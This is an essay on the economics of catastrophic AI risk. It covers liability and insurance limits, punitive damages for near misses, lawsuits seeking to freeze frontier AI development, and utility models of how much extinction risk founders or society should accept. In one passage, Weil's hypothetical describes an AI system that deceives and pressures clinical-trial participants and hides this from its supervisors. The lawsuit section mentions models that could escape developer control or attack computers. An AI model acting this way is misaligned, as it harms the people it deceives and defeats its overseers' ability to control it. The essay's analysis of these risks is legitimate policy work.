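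In *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?* (Waikar, 2018), Koudijs says it is unclear how much personal liability would be right. But the study suggests that removing part of a banker's possible loss made banks riskier without an obvious benefit to local business. It isolates the effect of limiting losses, because the presidents' pay was no more convex after the laws than before, but some presidents had household wealth that creditors could not reach.

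### When risk-shifting fails to appear

The wider evidence on whether shareholders gamble at creditors' expense is mixed. Koudijs and colleagues cite four studies that found no sign of it, including one on how companies invest their pension funds, and three that found some, including one on subprime mortgage lending. Managers may avoid such gambles because they fear damaging their reputation or losing a job whose skills are of little use elsewhere. Creditors may also watch closely enough to stop them.

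Fear of losing their jobs seems to make managers more cautious. When South Korea changed its bankruptcy law so that managers could keep their jobs after their company went bankrupt, companies took more risk. The American companies that suddenly faced lawsuits over a carcinogen are also a partial counterexample to the judgment-proof problem. Executives there with little convex pay cut debt and built up cash, although they could have left some of the losses to creditors and victims.

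In the crisis of 1893, American banks were less likely to fail when their managers owned more of the shares, but in the crisis of 2008, banks whose managers owned more shares did worse. Koudijs and colleagues suggest that this is because banks in the 1890s had less debt and their shareholders faced double liability. If so, a large shareholding makes a manager careful only when the manager would bear most of the losses. An AI founder with billions in shares would bear most of the losses from a failed product, but not from a disaster that costs ten times what the company is worth.

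### Insurance for an AI catastrophe

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance, even though an insurer could pay when the company cannot. If someone with $30,000 insures against a liability of $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about its average wealth never buys such a policy voluntarily.

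Governments could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that this works well if insurers can observe how careful the company is. In the example above, fair cover for $10 trillion of harm would cost $100 billion if the company spent $1 billion on safety, but $10 billion if it spent $10 billion on safety, so the company would spend the $10 billion. If the insurer could not observe this spending, it would charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured company would gain nothing by being careful.

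An insurer could inspect an AI developer's budgets and test results, but would largely have to guess how much the developer's spending and testing reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Insurers can also pay only what they own, so if none could pay $10 trillion, a policy that promised it would make the insurer judgment-proof as well.

As an alternative, Shavell considers letting a company take part in a dangerous activity only if it has enough assets. This rule doesn't reduce anyone's reason to be careful, so it is sometimes better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care. But it also shuts out some poorer companies whose projects would do more good than harm. In AI, it would favour the largest developers, and even they could not cover the worst outcomes.

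Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must carry insurance up to a limit, and the law protects them from liability above it. The public bears the remaining risk, and regulators impose safety rules. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have suggested that this might be a good model for AI.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil opposes capping liability for AI accidents. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that a cap made some sense for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. They do not know how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the very worst accidents. He would require more insurance as a system's dangerous capabilities grew, and a developer that could neither buy the insurance nor raise enough capital to do without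 it could not deploy the system. A cautious insurer could then influence the decision to deploy before anyone is hurt. This is probably the strongest argument for compulsory insurance, even if the insurer could never pay for a full catastrophe.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. His main remedy is to make developers pay for that risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

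Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and has trouble finding volunteers. It deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe, which would have cost $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

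American courts would probably resist such an award today. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the actual harm, and this award would be 200 times the harm. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and must do so before an accident has revealed anything about how the system fails.

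The $2 billion award makes the developer's expected liability equal the expected harm only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, each award would have to be $20 billion. Weil acknowledges that developers could largely ignore the threat of these awards if near misses were very unlikely, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones.

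For extinction, the damages again soon become too large to pay. Even at a low value of $1 million for each of eight billion lives, a 0.2% chance of extinction would be an expected loss of $16 trillion, more than any developer could pay after a near miss. A company worth $2 trillion could pay in full only if the chance of extinction had been no more than 0.025%. Punitive damages could therefore make a developer much more careful about catastrophes that cost a trillion dollars, but they would not be enough if the risk of extinction were as high as 1%, as in the earlier example of an AI leader's decision.

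In a February 2026 talk, Weil continued to promote the combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages (Harvard Law School, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2026).

### Asking a court to stop development

A court order to stop a dangerous activity does not depend on how much the defendant could pay afterwards. On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

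The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they object to five practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses human abilities in general
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
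- releasing models that could slip out of their developers' hands

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment. As evidence, they cite past attacks on websites by AI systems and statements by the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

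A leader's public estimate of the risk of catastrophe helps the plaintiffs, because it makes the danger harder for the company to dismiss as fantasy. A judge would still have to decide whether a possible future harm justifies stopping an activity that also produces large benefits. An order against five companies would also leave their competitors free to continue. No court had ruled on the case by the day after it was filed.

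Some state governments are asking for narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause suggests that developers can stop for a while when they have enough reason to, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused it.

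Developers may also face legal trouble for slowing down. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

### When nobody is left to collect

Debts, damages and insurance work only if someone is alive to collect. When the venture in the first example fails, the shareholders survive and the creditors bear most of the loss, but extinction would kill both groups. Elijah Drew's household could fall back on his wife's inheritance, but no law could preserve a family's wealth through extinction.

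Limited liability can help explain why an AI company would accept too much risk of a disaster that kills thousands of strangers and bankrupts the company, but not why its owner would accept a risk of dying in the disaster too.

Outsiders also put less pressure on a company over the risk of extinction than over other risks. A lender who fears bankruptcy charges more interest, but one who fears only extinction has no reason to, because the money would then be useless even if the lender had kept it. An insurer could likewise promise any sum in the event of extinction without charging more, because nobody would be left to claim it.

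Debt could still make an owner more willing to gamble, because it reduces what they give up by forgoing the safe option. Success turns 100 into 240 if there is no debt, but with a debt of 80 it turns the shareholders' 20 into 160, eight times as much. But they would be risking their lives as well as the 20, and whether eight times the money could make up for that depends on how much the extra money would improve their lives.

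## How much risk of death wealth can justify

The argument about AI leaders assumes that losing their fortune and life is a small loss compared with the prize. If the prize is only money, that assumption is hard to defend for someone who is already rich.

### The risk cutoff

Suppose a person can carry on as they are, or take a gamble that kills them with probability p and otherwise brings them the prize. They should take the gamble if

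(1 − p) × U(win) + p × U(death) > U(now)

Their risk cutoff, p*, is the probability at which the two sides are equal:

p* = (U(win) − U(now)) / (U(win) − U(death))

If we set the utility of death to zero, this becomes

p* = 1 − U(now)/U(win)

If death counts as zero, a person should accept a 50% risk of it only when winning would make their life at least twice as good as it is now. If winning would make their life 10% better, the highest risk worth accepting is about 9%.

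Setting the utility of death to zero assumes nothing by itself, because adding the same number to all three utilities leaves the choice unchanged. But U(now) must then be positive if the person prefers living to dying, and its size must reflect how strong that preference is. Using a single number for death also assumes that dying is equally bad whether the person is rich or poor, and whether they die alone or along with everyone else. The formula leaves out any failure that the person would consider worse than death.

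### What a year of life is worth

Economists estimate how strongly people prefer living from how much money people accept to take on a small risk of death, or pay to reduce one. Many studies use the higher wages of dangerous jobs. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra $100 for a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

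The economist Charles Jones uses it to calculate the value of a single year. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, takes $10 million as typical for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes each year worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. In symbols, where c is consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

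Here u(c) is the utility of a year alive at consumption level c, and u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts it into money. The ratio is usually greater than one because utility is concave.

The figure of six is uncertain. *Standard RIA Values 2026*, a guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services, draws on a review that put the value of a statistical life between $4.2 million and $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, with a midpoint of $9 million. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012, but its estimate rose only because the department adjusts it for prices and incomes, which also raise consumption.

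Jones combines the figure of six with a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

The risk aversion coefficient γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones chooses it so that a year of life is worth six years of average consumption. If average consumption is set to 1, ū is 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

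If γ is above 1, utility is bounded and ū is the ceiling. With γ = 2, an average American already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7. Unlimited consumption could add only one more unit, so they should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death for it, or about 14%. Uncertainty about the value of life does not change this very much, since the low and high ends of the health department's range would give cutoffs of about 26% and 10%.

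### Growth against extinction

Jones's paper, which appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), has two models. In the simpler one, society can run an AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones notes that these risks are invented for illustration.

Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if the growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. This holds while v(c), the value of a year of life relative to consumption, is below 10%/1% = 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. v(c) starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, it rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption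 up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would be 5, which is below the starting value of v(c), so society should never turn the AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

In the second model, all the extinction risk comes at once, when society adopts AI. If humanity survives, consumption grows faster forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. People discount the future by 1% a year and have a 1% yearly chance of dying from other causes. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking if AI does not lengthen lives.

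| γ | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Everyone in the model has the same consumption and runs the same risk, so these are also the cutoffs of an average person who cares only about their own life. With γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 7.1% here instead of 14%, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people closer to the ceiling anyway. (If AI also halved the mortality hazard, the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 would all be above 25%.)

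If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing", and notes that much of economics assumes γ is above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same divide in a model where the danger grows with consumption, up to a limit. When γ is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When γ is 1 or less, society should tolerate much more, and the amount depends heavily on how fast AI makes the economy grow.

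### A founder who is already rich

The next table compares the cutoffs of an average American with those of a founder who consumes 100 times as much, about $4 million a year, using the simple formula and ignoring ordinary growth. The prize is either a thousand times their present consumption or unlimited consumption. A cutoff of 100% means they would accept any risk short of certain death.

| γ | Average person, 1,000 times | Average person, unlimited | Founder, 1,000 times | Founder, unlimited |
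|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 1 | 54% | 100% | 39% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 45% | 63% | 25% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 25% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 14% | 14% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.0008% | 0.0008% |

With γ = 2, the founder's utility is already 6.99 out of a maximum of 7. Even infinite consumption would justify only about a 0.14% risk of death, a hundredth of the risk it would justify for the average person. The founder should therefore refuse the 1% risk in the earlier example of an AI leader's decision, though an average person should accept it for a large enough prize.

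A hundred times average consumption is also modest for someone who owns billions. If an Anthropic founder kept $4 billion after giving away the stock they have pledged, and spent 2% of it a year, they would consume 2,000 times the average, and their cutoff would be about 0.007%.

With logarithmic utility, the founder should accept a 39% risk of death for a further thousandfold gain, compared with the 54% that an average person should accept for a thousandfold gain of their own. In Jones's simpler model, the founder should not turn on the AI at all, while an average person would want to run it for 40 years. A year of the founder's life is worth 10.6 times their yearly consumption, so for them a 1% chance of death slightly outweighs the benefit of 10% growth.

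Jones concludes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble their lives for higher living standards, and richer people much less willing. One person should likewise become less willing as they grow richer. With γ = 2, if a founder has an average income when they start the company and later consumes 100 times as much, the highest risk of death they should accept falls to a hundredth of its original level.

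So the argument about AI leaders gets the effect of money backwards, unless γ is below 1. It could still hold if the leader wants something other than consumption, such as power, or if their γ is well below 2. The founder would accept a 1% risk of death in return for unlimited consumption only if their γ were below about 1.65, and a 10% risk only if it were below about 1.28.

An AI leader may also face the same decision with each new system. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) considers a version of the model with faster population growth, where the acceptable risk becomes very high. Harsimony says that taking such a risk once might be fine, but that a society that used the same rule repeatedly would be sure to ruin itself.

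How serious this is for an individual again depends on the ceiling on their utility. If a person takes a series of gambles, each exactly at their cutoff, their chance of surviving them all is their utility before the first gamble divided by their utility after the last. With γ = 2, the founder's utility can never rise above 7, so their chance of survival would be at least 99.86% however many gambles they took. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, they would have only about a one-in-three chance of surviving three gambles that each multiplied their consumption by a thousand.

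### How fast extra money loses its value

The founder's cutoff therefore depends mainly on γ, and the evidence suggests that γ is uncomfortably close to 1. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. They found that the published estimates were too high on average because of publication bias, which arises when some results get published more readily than others. After correcting for this, they put the mean at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also found that economists who assume a value for γ tend to choose a higher one than the estimates support.

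In *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, Chetty (2006) estimated γ from how much people work. If extra money quickly lost its value, people would work much less when their wages rose. They do not cut back enough for γ to be much above 2, and Chetty's mean estimate was about 1.

A γ of 1 would help the argument about AI leaders a lot, but these studies measure how people respond to fairly ordinary changes in income or investments. The founder's cutoff depends on γ at levels of consumption that hardly anyone has experienced. A person could have a γ of 1 until they spend $4 million a year and a γ of 3 above that, because they run out of things to buy. Their utility would then be bounded, even though their behaviour when they were poorer would have suggested otherwise.

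Very low consumption gives another reason not to trust a single γ. With γ = 2, Jones's utility function becomes negative when consumption falls below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Taken literally, this means that people who consume less would be better off dead. Jones points out that Americans live about 50 times better than people in the poorest countries, and that most people in history were not much better off than those countries are now. Nearly all of these people presumably preferred to stay alive, so a γ of 2 or 3 cannot be right at such low consumption if the rest of the formula is correct. With logarithmic utility, the problem arises only below about $100 a year.

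In principle, we could estimate a founder's γ from what they pay for their own safety. Suppose they have 40 years left, consume $4 million a year, and can pay to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed. They should be willing to pay about $11 million if γ = 2, but only about $170,000 if γ = 1 (logarithmic utility). A founder's spending on bodyguards and private doctors might therefore be better evidence of how they value their life than their investments are.

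### Whether rich people are less averse to risk

The table uses the same γ for the founder and the average person, but people may become less averse to risk as they grow richer. The usual test is to compare the share of savings that people hold in risky assets such as stocks. If γ is the same at every level of wealth, and nothing else interferes, this share should be the same for rich and poor.

Calvet and Sodini (2014), in *Twin Picks*, found among Swedish twins that the share of financial wealth held in risky assets rises with financial wealth, but at a slowing rate. This suggests that risk aversion falls as wealth grows. But Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences*, found the opposite pattern among winners of Swedish lotteries, which come close to a perfect experiment because chance decides who gets rich. Among players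 who already owned stocks, winning $100,000 lowered the risky share by about five percentage points, and the effect lasted at least four years.

The lottery result does not show that money makes people more risk-averse. A future salary is a fairly safe asset that nobody can sell, so people who expect to earn a lot can take more risk with their savings. After a big win, the salary is a smaller share of their wealth, and they should hold more of their savings in safe assets even if their γ stays the same or falls. A model of this kind by Briggs and colleagues, in which people also get used to their standard of living, predicted a fall of 5.2 points.

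Meeuwis (2020), in *Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences*, separated the two influences using data on millions of American retirement investors. They moved more of their savings into stocks when their income rose permanently, and slightly less than before when their investments did well. The first effect was larger, whereas the two should cancel out if risk aversion were constant. Meeuwis estimates that a permanent 10% rise in income lowers risk aversion by 1.7% on average.

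This is probably the best evidence for the flatter preferences that the argument needs. A hundredfold rise in income is about 48 rises of 10%. If each of them lowered γ by 1.7%, a γ of 2 would fall to about 0.9, and utility would no longer have a ceiling unless γ rose again. But this extrapolates a very long way, from ordinary savers to billionaires. Also, a γ of 3 would fall only to about 1.3, where utility still has a ceiling.

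Surveys also suggest that rich people, and rich entrepreneurs especially, are more willing to take risks. *Risk preference and entrepreneurial investment at the top of the wealth distribution* (Fossen, König and Schröder, 2023) used a German survey that asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Willingness rose with wealth among the richest tenth, but did not vary with wealth for most of the population. Business owners in the richest tenth averaged 6.6, compared with 5.2 for other people in that tenth and 5.1 for people outside it who owned no business. These rich business owners had 42% of their wealth in their own businesses.

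Some of this must be selection, because people who take big risks and win end up in the richest tenth, while those who lose do not. Whether wealth caused the boldness hardly matters for the argument about AI, as long as bold people are in charge. However, a score of 6.6 cannot be converted into a γ, and investing in one's own company is very different from risking one's life.

### Heirs and the value of money after death

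Many founders have children and can leave them a fortune, which makes an ordinary death less bad for these parents. Extinction kills the children too, so these parents should accept less risk of extinction than of ordinary death. Estimates of the value of a statistical life are based on the risks of ordinary deaths, which families and friends survive. If that kind of death is assigned a utility of zero, extinction should have a negative utility for anyone who cares about other people's survival.

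Suppose a founder thinks that losing everyone they love would be as bad as dying. With logarithmic utility, their cutoff for the thousandfold gain falls from 39% to about 25%. With γ = 2, their cutoff for unlimited consumption falls from 0.14% to about 0.07%. Winning would also make the founder's children richer, but if utility has a ceiling, a billionaire's children are already close to it.

The risk of dying from other causes also affects how a person should trade money against survival. *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) calls this the "dead-anyway" effect. A person who will probably die soon has little use for the money they keep, so they should be willing to give up more of it for a slightly better chance of living. Someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure.

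In one example, a person with wealth of 50 and a 25% chance of dying would pay 15.7 to reduce that chance to 18.75%. With the same preferences, they would pay only about 13.7 for the same 6.25-point reduction from 6.25% to zero. Similarly, a rational player of Russian roulette should pay more to remove one of four bullets from a six-chamber gun than to remove the only bullet, though most people think the opposite. With three bullets left, the player still has an even chance of dying, and money would be worth less to them if they die. An opposing "high-payment" effect arises because each further dollar hurts more as the payer becomes poorer, and this effect can be stronger for large reductions in risk.

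An AI leader who thinks that humanity is probably doomed has less to lose by gambling, but also less to win, because they can enjoy the prize only if they survive the other dangers. Suppose rival companies create a 50% chance of killing a founder with logarithmic utility, whatever the founder does. For the thousandfold gain, the founder should add at most about 20 percentage points to that risk, half of the usual 39. Pessimism gives a leader a reason to gamble more only if they can spend the winnings before the disaster, or if the gamble would also reduce the other dangers.

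Pessimism should also make the founder spend more on safety. Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, show that if a person has no heirs and no access to insurance, halving their chance of survival doubles what they would pay for a small improvement in it. They also show that the effect can reverse for someone who supports a family on a salary and cannot buy life insurance. The salary stops when the person dies, so a dollar may be worth more to the family after the death than before it. A higher risk of death then makes the person less willing to spend money on survival. Breyer and Felder report that the evidence is inconclusive, and that in one questionnaire study people mostly offered more for a reduction in risk when their initial risk was smaller.

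The reversal depends on a family that outlives the earner, so it does not apply to extinction, where the dead-anyway effect works as Pratt and Zeckhauser describe. A founder who believes extinction is likely has little selfish reason to keep money that could be spent on making it less likely.

### Outcomes worse than death

The cutoff falls further if the founder fears an outcome worse than death, such as living under a hostile machine. The average utility of the ways the gamble could fail then replaces U(death) in the first formula for the cutoff, and it may be well below zero.

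Even a small chance of an outcome worse than death can greatly lower the cutoff. Suppose nine in ten failures kill the founder, and the tenth leaves them in a state ten times as far below death as their present life is above it. With logarithmic utility, this lowers their cutoff for the thousandfold gain from 39% to about 25%, as much as losing everyone they love did in the earlier example. If the worst outcome were ten times worse again, the cutoff would be about 6%. If there were no limit to how bad it could be, the cutoff could be arbitrarily close to zero. A ceiling on utility does not prevent this, because it limits only how good life can get.

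Less exotic failures can matter too. A disaster might kill millions of people but spare the founder, who would then have to live with having caused it. Some people, though not all, would rather die than live with that.

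## Power and status as prizes

Extra consumption is worth little to a founder who already has billions, so money alone cannot justify much risk to their life. First place in the AI race, or power over what happens afterwards, might justify more risk, because even a billionaire can lack both.

### Why cautious people buy lottery tickets

Many people insure their homes and also buy lottery tickets. Concave utility explains the insurance but not the tickets, which cost more than they pay back on average. In 1948 the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage explained both with a single utility curve. In *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*, Appelbaum and Katz describe the curve as concave, then convex, then concave again. Someone just below the convex stretch will insure against a loss but also pay for a small chance of a gain large enough to carry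 them past that stretch. The final concave stretch helps explain why lotteries offer several large prizes instead of a single enormous prize.

A billionaire is presumably far beyond the convex part of the curve, so the curve does not explain why an AI leader would gamble. It also does not explain why the convex part begins at one level of wealth rather than another.

### Caring about rank

People may care about being richer than others as well as about being rich. Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, shows that this can produce a curve like Friedman and Savage's. In a simple case from the working-paper version (1990), a person with wealth w has utility

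V(w) = u(w) + α × F(w)

Here u(w) is ordinary concave utility, F(w) is the share of the population that is poorer, and α is how much the person cares about rank. The curvature of V determines their attitude to risk:

V″(w) = u″(w) + α × f′(w)

The density f(w) measures how many people have wealth close to w, and f′(w) is positive where slightly richer people outnumber slightly poorer ones. Suppose 1,000 people are slightly richer than someone and 400 are slightly poorer. If that person makes a small fair bet, they pass 1,000 people by winning and fall behind only 400 by losing. They will take the bet if they care enough about rank.

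Near the top of the wealth distribution, the effect reverses. There are fewer people at each higher level of wealth, so a billionaire who loses a bet falls behind more people than they would have passed by winning. Caring about rank in this way makes the rich more cautious. In Robson's simple case, only people in the lower half of the distribution seek risk, which fits some evidence that poorer people spend a larger share of their wealth on lotteries.

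Anyone who rises in rank pushes someone else down without compensating them. Robson finds that a tax correcting for this would tend to tax fair bets by poorer people and subsidise those by richer people. But lost rank is the only harm to others in the model, so it gives no reason to subsidise bets that endanger other people's lives.

Status can also make consumption more enjoyable, for instance by giving a person access to clubs and friends. Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, show that people may then want to gamble for status and consumption together. Suppose two people share 100 units of consumption and one high-status position. Utility is the square root of consumption, doubled for whoever holds the position. If the low-status person gets 80 units as compensation and the other gets 20, both have a utility of 8.9. If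 they instead toss a coin for the position and 80 units together, the winner's utility is 17.9 and the loser's is 4.5, an average of 11.2. Both prefer the coin toss, even though their utility is concave in consumption.

Someone who already has the position and at least 80 units has no reason to gamble. AI founders are probably in a similar situation, unless advanced AI creates a position far above any that exists today.

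Roussanov (2008), in *Diversification and its Discontents*, measures status by a household's wealth relative to the total wealth of the economy. Investors who want status hold concentrated portfolios, because an investment that makes everyone richer does not put them ahead. This could help explain why founders keep so much of their wealth in one company. The desire for status gives founders no reason to welcome a risk of extinction, because extinction would not put anyone ahead.

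Some evidence suggests that status affects how chief executives behave. In *Status, Marriage, and Managers' Attitudes to Risk*, Roussanov and Savor argued that unmarried executives gain more from status because they are competing for partners. They found that companies with single chief executives had more volatile shares and invested more aggressively, and that the difference was smaller for older executives. The result held when they used differences in state divorce laws to predict who was married, so a tendency for bold people to stay single probably doesn't fully explain it. But married executives may also be more careful because they have families to support, which has nothing to do with status.

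### A separate reward for first place

A few companies lead the AI race, so overtaking a single rival could matter more to a founder than passing thousands of people on a list of the rich. Suppose an entrepreneur has wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility, and their only rival has 120. They are offered a bet that would leave them with 50 or 150 at even odds. If they care only about consumption, they refuse. If being ahead of the rival is worth more to them than a one-third increase in wealth, they accept. If it is worth as much as doubling their wealth, they would even accept 34 or 150 at the same odds, an average loss of 8.

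An entrepreneur who starts with 130 is already in first place. A bet that would either halve their wealth or raise it by half risks that position and can't improve it, so they refuse the bet no matter how much they value being first.

The same reasoning applies when the founder risks their life. The next table again uses the founder who consumes 100 times the average, with γ = 2 and a utility of 6.99 out of a possible 7. Winning brings unlimited consumption and first place. The table gives the value of first place as a percentage of the most utility that consumption can provide.

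| Value of first place | Cutoff if holding back means coming second | Cutoff if the founder stays first anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 0.13% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.07% |

Even a small value placed on first place can change the founder's decision. If first place is worth 1% as much to them as a life of unlimited consumption, they should accept the 1% risk of death that they would have refused for money alone. This holds only if they would otherwise come second. A founder who can stay in front without gambling has even less reason to gamble if they value first place highly, because they would lose it by dying.

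### Four kinds of prize

A person's rank cannot improve once they are first, although they may then set themselves a higher target. Rank is also of little use to them after death, when somebody else takes their place.

Control over other people has a maximum, but someone who has some control may want more to protect what they have. Its value can also jump at a threshold. If shareholders decide by majority vote, going from 49% to 51% of the votes matters far more than going from 51% to 80%, so a person just below the threshold may have a convex payoff. A person's control ends when they die, though they may be able to choose a successor.

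Fame can last long after death. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier had built a rocket-powered car, train and plane by 1929, and died the next year when an experimental engine exploded. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses Valier as an example of an inventor killed by their own work. A person who wants to be remembered may find such a death less bad, and so accept a higher risk of it. Someone already sure of being remembered probably gains less from further fame.

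Influence over the long-run future is the prize least likely to lose its value as a person gets more of it. If someone thinks twice as many happy lives are twice as good, the value of that influence has no obvious limit, and they don't need to be alive for it to matter. But someone with this view also loses the most from extinction. If they count extinction as zero and think the future would be 95% as good in other people's hands, they should accept at most a 5% risk of extinction to shape it themselves. To accept a 50% risk, they would have to think the future would be at most half as good without them in charge.

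All four prizes are worthless to a self-interested person if humanity goes extinct. Fame and long-run influence can partly make up for an ordinary death, but not for extinction, so they give a leader no reason to treat the two risks alike.

An exception is someone who regards intelligent machines as worthy successors. The supplement quotes an account of an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". A leader with Page's view might see a world of machines as part of their legacy, and would then lose less from human extinction.

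### Who controls the AI companies

Anthropic's founders have largely separated their control of the company from their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that together they own about 10% of the company. If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% and still control 50.1% of the voting power in most shareholder votes.

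Anthropic's seven founders hold votes through a single special share, which belongs to a holding company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that issuing more stock cannot dilute these votes, and that founders keep a say in how to use them even after giving away 98% of their own stock. If most of the founders cannot agree, the votes follow those of the public shareholders. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

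Investors accepted these terms when they bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total, in the public offering that Anthropic (2026) completed on 20 November. The company had warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

The pledges suggest that the founders value control, or what they can do with it, more than further consumption. But the pledges are weak evidence of how much the founders would sacrifice for control, because a person who keeps billions gives up very little by donating money they would never have spent.

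Founders of other technology companies have similar power. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, and SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before it went public. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement is therefore not a sign that its founders want power more than other founders do, though Zuckerberg and Musk have not separated their votes from their wealth in the same way.

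Anthropic's founders also face limits on what they can do. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. However, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely.

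Since they already have this control, they would need to gamble only if they could lose their position by holding back. They may well believe they could. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A founder who believes that and values first place has a cutoff from the middle column of the table. A founder who thinks Anthropic could slow down and keep its lead has a far lower cutoff, from the right-hand column.

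### What AI leaders say about their motives

Musk has been unusually open about his motives. In June 2025 he said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI until he realised it was going to happen with or without him. He said he could be either a spectator or a participant, and preferred to participate. He has also said that AI will most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

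A person who only wants to be present when advanced AI arrives gets what they want even if it then kills them. Suppose that seeing it arrive is worth 10% to the founder in the table, and that they will see it only if they take the gamble. Their cutoff is then about 10%. This is slightly above the 9.2% cutoff for a first place of the same value, because they would enjoy first place only if they survived. But if AI is coming anyway, as Musk believes, he could see it without building it. By building it, he gains a part in the event and perhaps some influence over how it turns out.

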